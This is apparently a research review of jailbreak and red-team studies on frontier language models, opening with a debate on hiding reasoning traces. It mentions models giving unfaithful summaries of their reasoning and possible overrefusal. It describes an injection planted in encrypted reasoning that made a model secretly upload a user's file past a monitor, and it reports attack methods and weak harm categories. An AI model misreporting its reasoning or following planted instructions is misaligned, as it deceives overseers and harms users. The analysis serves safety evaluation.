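The strongest safety argument for hiding traces is that they can contain harmful material. A provider that hides them can let its model reason freely about a dangerous request and check only what the user receives. Panfilov and colleagues count this as a benefit. Kuo and colleagues ask whether models need to display their safety reasoning in particular, since an attacker would most want to study that part. AutoRAN's results suggest that hiding it would hinder a strong attacker only slightly.

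Hiding traces puts honest users at risk because they can't tell what personal information the encrypted text contains and may publish it by accident. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks of reasoning from public logs and recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and keys. In logs from real users, 64 of the 704 private items they found appeared nowhere in the visible conversation.

Attackers can also hide instructions in encrypted reasoning. In one test, the researchers planted an instruction in a block of o4-mini's reasoning and passed that block to GPT-5.6 Sol, which treated it as its own earlier reasoning. When a user asked for an ordinary script to edit a presentation, the model wrote one that also uploaded the file to another server. Neither the user nor a monitoring program that read only the visible conversation could have seen the instruction.

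Summaries don't fully solve these problems, because they can misrepresent the reasoning. For one competition problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described the model working through the geometry, but the decoded trace began with the model recognising the problem and stating the answer from memory. Panfilov and colleagues report a considerable number of unfaithful summaries but don't give a rate. An auditor who wants to know whether a model applied a safety rule or refused for some other reason would need the trace itself.

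Panfilov and colleagues conclude that, commercial interests aside, giving users the full reasoning seems better because many more people could then check it. They suggest that providers might eventually stop encrypting the traces of older models. That would limit the commercial loss, but it could also give attackers harmful material from models never trained to keep it out of their traces.

A provider could instead check the trace with the same classifiers it uses on answers, and withhold only the passages they flag. Users and auditors could still read most of the reasoning, including the parts that help them find ordinary mistakes. An attacker could infer from a gap roughly where the target became suspicious, but could already learn much of that from a refusal. The greater risk is that the classifiers would miss harmful material spread across thousands of tokens of rough notes, so the provider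 would need to test them on traces before relying on them.

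## Do the gains hold for every kind of harm?

An overall success rate can hide a serious weakness on one subject. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026, Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence) gives the most detailed breakdown by subject, covering three Claude models and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Each model was weak on different subjects, including some where the rules are strict. The only comparable results for OpenAI's reasoning models seem to be for o1 and o3-mini on questions about crime, where PAIR and TAP worked about equally well in every category.

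### How the Italian study worked

The three targets were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1. Franco attacked them with HackAgent, a tool from the institute's security lab, using four kinds of attack. TAP could make up to 24 queries per request and PAIR up to 96. PAP rewrote each request once to make it more persuasive, without reacting to the target's reply. The fourth was a set of six static disguises, such as ciphers, split-up requests and role-play. The attacker models were open-weight Qwen models that don't refuse harmful tasks.

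During each attack, a scoring model flagged replies that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed them, and Franco counted a success only if at least four judges found the reply harmful. The first edition, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, used a majority vote of three judges and put the highest success rate against Opus 4.8 above 11%. Under the stricter rule, it is 8.5%.

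Franco doesn't state whether the target models were reasoning. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 must have been, because customers can't switch their reasoning off (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* and *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*). On Opus 4.8, reasoning is off unless the customer turns it on, according to Anthropic's prompting advice for that model. Opus 4.8 may therefore have answered without reasoning, so any difference between it and the Fable models is harder to interpret.

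Anthropic trained all three models with its own methods, so the study doesn't test OpenAI's deliberative alignment. It can still show how much a current model's protection varies by type of harm.

### Results by type of attack

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (incomplete) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

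The first three rows give shares of requests, but the last row gives shares of attempts because Franco tried all six disguises on every request. Even if each of the 80 successful attempts against Opus 4.8 was on a different request, the disguises would have worked on only 1% of requests.

Franco concludes that disguising a request is no longer a viable attack on frontier models unless the attacker also adapts. That goes further than the evidence, because the six disguises tested are well-known types that developers have had time to train against. CodeAttack and SeqBreak, two static attacks which the study did not test, had each done better than TAP against earlier Claude models.

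The two PAIR figures aren't comparable. PAIR covered 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 but only 27 for Fable 5, because a technical fault stopped the run. Cybersecurity accounts for 134 of PAIR's 333 successes against Opus 4.8. On ethical and social harms, which PAIR covered fully for both models, it succeeded more often against Fable 5 (9.2%) than against Opus 4.8 (6.4%). The 4.7% for Fable 5 is a share of the requests that PAIR attacked, so finishing the run could have raised or lowered it, although Franco calls it a lower bound.

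Most successes came early. TAP ran for at most three rounds, and the first produced about 52% of its successes against Fable 5 and 54% against Fable 5.1. These shares are approximate because the totals behind them don't match the confirmed counts. The first round used only 3 of the 24 queries, so it would have produced about an eighth of the successes if every query had the same small chance of working. PAIR's successes against Opus 4.8 also came mostly in the first two rounds. Some requests evidently worked in almost any reasonable disguise, while the others kept failing despite further refinement, at least within these budgets.

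Refinement added little against Fable 5.1. PAP, which rewrites a request once, succeeded almost as often as a full TAP search and more often than TAP's first round, which succeeded on just under 5% of requests. Both Fable models had reasoning switched on, but Fable 5 resisted PAP almost completely, so having reasoning on doesn't explain resistance to persuasion.

### When the target doesn't reply

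Fable 5 often returned an empty reply, which a judge can never count as harmful. Across TAP and PAP, Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Franco therefore also calculated success rates among the attempts that got a reply.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, attempts with a reply | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| TAP, success among those | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
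| PAP, attempts with a reply | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| PAP, success among those | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Franco doesn't publish separate reply rates for the two attacks, but they can be calculated from the other figures. TAP succeeded on 5.02% of all attempts against Fable 5 and 9.74% of those that got a reply, so about 52% of attempts got a reply (5.02 ÷ 9.74). For all three models, these calculated rates average to the published totals, so the main calculation is consistent.

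Without the empty replies, Fable 5 has almost no advantage over Opus 4.8 under TAP, but it keeps a large one under PAP. Franco infers that the models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasion, not search. This is plausible, but each model's rate covers only the requests it answered, which may differ between models. If Fable 5 gave empty replies to the most obviously harmful half, its rate would come from a harder set of requests than Opus 4.8's. A fairer comparison would use only requests that all three models answered.

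An empty reply protects people as well as a written refusal does, so the rates over all requests better measure what an attacker can obtain. But Fable 5 might stay silent on harmless requests too. Franco tested no harmless prompts, so the study can't show how much of Fable 5's safety comes from overrefusal.

Separate safety programs may have caused some of the empty replies. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers on Fable 5 that can block a request before the model writes anything, which leaves the reply empty. These classifiers, like those on Fable 5.1, cover cyberattacks, dangerous biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Opus 4.8 may also be affected, since Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that can interrupt any model from Claude 4 onwards.

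The cyber classifier can't easily account for most of Fable 5's non-answers, because only about 9% of the requests concern cybersecurity. The model can also refuse on its own, and Anthropic notes in its guide to fallback and billing that both kinds of refusal return the same stop signal. If a classifier caused the refusal, an additional label identifies it. Repeating the study and recording those labels could show which requests the classifiers blocked and which the model refused.

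### The change of attacker model

Franco tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with Qwen3-32B as the attacker, then tested Fable 5.1 some months later with a newer attacker, Qwen3.8-27B. The higher attack success rates against Fable 5.1 could therefore be due to a weaker target, a better attacker, or both.

Franco argues that the attacker can't explain the whole difference, for three reasons. First, the two attackers are similar in size and origin. Second, Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety, and a stronger attacker shouldn't make a target look safer. Third, a stronger attacker should help about equally with every attack, but the gap between the two Fable models was 16-fold under PAP and "exactly zero" under TAP among attempts with a reply.

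The third argument doesn't fit the study's figures. Under TAP, the success rates among attempts that got a reply were 9.7% and 12.1%, a difference too large to be chance with several thousand replies per model. The PAP counts, 33 and 597 successes, differ 18-fold. A better attacker model also probably wouldn't help every attack equally. PAP depends entirely on one persuasive rewrite, so a model that writes more persuasively could improve PAP much more than TAP, which can recover from a poor first prompt.

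The scoring of replies during TAP searches also changed. In the first round of testing, a separate model, Qwen3.7 Max, scored the replies, but for Fable 5.1 the attacker model scored them. The five judges later confirmed 94% of the flagged TAP successes against Fable 5.1 but only 60% of those against Fable 5. TAP stops when the scorer reports a success, so about 260 searches against Fable 5 ended on a reply that the judges rejected. If all of them had continued and eventually succeeded, TAP's success rate against Fable 5 would have been 8.4%, close to the 8.8% against Fable 5.1. That is the most extreme case, but it makes the TAP results weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is less robust.

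Franco treats the direction of the change between the two Fable models as reliable and its size as uncertain. That seems reasonable for PAP, because a change of attacker alone probably wouldn't produce an 18-fold gap. Attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker would show how much of the gap comes from the change of attacker, but Franco has not done this.

The ranking of the other pair, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1, depends on how many judges must agree. Over TAP and PAP together, attacks succeed more often against Fable 5.1 if at least three of the five judges must find a reply harmful, but more often against Opus 4.8 if one or two are enough. Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate at every threshold. The judges see only the replies that the scorer flagged, so they can remove false successes but can't recover missed ones.

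### Results by kind of harm

The table shows TAP's success rate in each category.

| Kind of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social, such as hate speech | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Privacy and data | 4.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Physical safety | 6.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Fraud and other crime | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Information and politics | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
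| Sexual, violent and offensive content | 8.8% | 5.6% | 10.8% |
| Intellectual property | 3.3% | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Advice and decision-making | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |

Opus 4.8 was weakest on child safety, a category PAIR didn't cover. PAIR succeeded most often against Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, with 18.5% of requests.

PAP's results differed more between models. Its success rate against Fable 5 did not exceed 0.8% in any category. Its highest rate against Opus 4.8 was 7.0%, on cybersecurity, and its highest against Fable 5.1 was 15.7%, on fraud and other crime, where it did better than TAP.

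Franco also divided the categories into 55 subcategories, combining the TAP and PAP results:

- Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware (26.7%), software exploits (21.9%) and evading age checks (19.8%).
- Fable 5 did worst on misinformation (21.7%), where it was also the weakest of the three models.
- Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation (45.6%), followed by white-collar crime (31.7%), violence and gore (27.6%) and insults or harassment (27.4%).

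Almost no attacks succeeded against the two Fable models on the first two of Opus 4.8's weak subjects. The subcategories range from 28 to 599 requests, so chance affects the rates for the smaller ones much more.

Franco writes that Fable 5 was the most robust model in nine of the ten categories when TAP and PAP are combined, but the published counts show it leading in eight. Fable 5.1 did slightly better on child safety, as did Opus 4.8 on information and politics (3.5% compared with 3.8%).

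### Do clear rules protect better?

Zaremba and colleagues attributed o1's failures on misuse questions to ambiguity in OpenAI's policies. If they are right, attacks should rarely succeed on subjects with strict rules, such as child exploitation and ransomware, and often succeed on dual-use subjects, such as persuasion and politics.

Fable 5.1 fits the prediction quite well, because it did worst on psychological manipulation, where the same information can help a manipulator or a potential victim. Franco read a sample of the replies that all five judges had found harmful, and about a fifth of them began with a refusal, a warning or an educational framing and then gave the information anyway. One reply listed manipulation tactics as signs to recognise. Franco counts this as a jailbreak because the attacker gets what the original request asked for. A company's policy could still reasonably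 allow such a list, in which case the model would have followed its rules.

Misinformation, Fable 5's weakest subject, also fits the prediction. A persuasive false article can be propaganda, fiction or teaching material, and it is hard to write a rule that separates them.

The child-safety results are strong evidence against the explanation. Few subjects have stricter rules, yet child safety was the worst category for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 under TAP. The explanation could still hold if the successes came mainly from ambiguous subcategories. Evading age checks might be one, since some adults want to avoid them for privacy. But that subcategory can't account for all of Opus 4.8's child-safety failures under TAP and PAP, because Franco also reports a confirmed success in the child-trafficking subcategory. To account for them all, it would have to contain 54% of the category's requests. Without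 the full subcategory rates and sizes, we can't tell how much of the problem it explains.

Cybersecurity doesn't fit well either. Much security work is dual-use, since defenders study the same weaknesses as attackers, so the explanation predicts high attack success rates. Opus 4.8's rates were high, but they included phishing and ransomware, where a request to extort a company is hard to read as innocent. The Fable models' rates were close to zero across the category. Their classifiers may be responsible, and Anthropic warns that these can also block harmless security work. A developer can evidently protect a dual-use subject without a clear rule if it accepts more refusals of legitimate requests.

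The differences between the models are perhaps the best evidence that ambiguity in the original requests was not the main cause. All three models received the same requests, so ambiguity should have made them weak on the same subjects, but their weak subjects hardly overlapped. Anthropic may have changed its rules between models, and the change of attacker complicates the comparison with Fable 5.1, but neither so easily explains a gap as large as the one between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 on ransomware.

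A simpler explanation is that protection depends on which subjects the developer has worked on most. That would account for the low cybersecurity rates of the two models with a cyber classifier. It would also account for child safety, where TAP's success rate fell by 46% from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, against a newer attacker. Franco takes this fall as a sign that targeted fixes work. (The study describes it elsewhere as more than a halving, which its figures don't support.)

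A narrower version of the ambiguity explanation remains possible. An attacker can add an innocent purpose to a request on almost any subject, including one with strict rules. Even if the rules clearly forbid the original request, they may not be clear about the rewritten one. In the successful attacks that Franco describes, Opus 4.8 accepted purposes such as security training or helping parents protect their children. Success rates by category can't test this version because the categories are based on the requests' original wording.

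If the narrower version is right, a strict rule on a subject protects less than it seems to. The model would also have to judge whether the stated purpose is believable and whether the answer would be dangerous even if that purpose were believable.

### o1 and o3-mini on questions about crime

*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks down results for two OpenAI reasoning models by kind of harm. Its 630 questions cover 76 types of crime, based mainly on California law and the Model Penal Code, a model statute that has influenced criminal law in many US states. It groups the crimes into those against people, property, society and animals.

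PAIR had 25 queries per question (five chains of five rounds), while TAP's settings allowed up to 57. PAP tried five persuasion techniques and kept the most successful attempt. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored the replies from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (the most harmful). The table shows average scores, not success rates, and includes GPT-4o for comparison.

| Attack and target | People | Property | Society | Animals |
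|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, GPT-4o | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| PAIR, o1 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| PAIR, o3-mini | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| TAP, GPT-4o | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| TAP, o1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| TAP, o3-mini | 4.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| PAP, GPT-4o | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| PAP, o1 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| PAP, o3-mini | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

o1 and o3-mini were much safer than GPT-4o under PAP, in all four categories. Under PAIR and TAP, they were no safer overall. OpenAI's own tests of o1 had shown a similar contrast between fixed and adaptive attacks. On this benchmark, the gain from OpenAI's newer training depends much more on the type of attack than on the kind of crime.

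Tseng and colleagues conclude that language models in general are more vulnerable to jailbreaks about crimes against society than to those about crimes against individuals. For o1, the difference is negligible under TAP (4.7 and 4.6) and reversed under PAIR.

Crimes against animals are the main exception. Under PAP, both reasoning models scored almost a point higher on them than on any other category. Gaps in coverage may explain this better than unclear rules, since cruelty to animals isn't an especially ambiguous crime. Earlier jailbreak benchmarks largely ignored crimes against animals, and developers' safety training may have too. Tseng and colleagues also found that crime types missing from earlier benchmarks tended to produce more harmful replies.

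The scores probably overstate how often the models broke their own rules. Tseng and colleagues assume that everyone who asks one of these questions intends harm, so every dual-use case counts against the model. Their judges sometimes disagreed on such cases. For a reply about making an anonymous dating profile, one judge gave a 1 because it read the advice as privacy protection, another gave a 4 because the advice could help someone deceive people, and Gemini gave a 3.

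The low PAP scores also call for caution. Tseng and colleagues limited each target's output to 600 tokens. If that limit included hidden reasoning, o1 and o3-mini may sometimes have run out of tokens before answering, which would have made them look safer than they were. This can't have happened very often under PAIR and TAP, where the scores were high.

LJ-Bench can't test the clear-rules explanation directly, because its four categories group harms by victim, not by how clear the rules are. There seems to be no published breakdown of PAIR or TAP results by kind of harm for o3, GPT-5 or the GPT-6 models. The results by category in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card cover only fixed jailbreaks.
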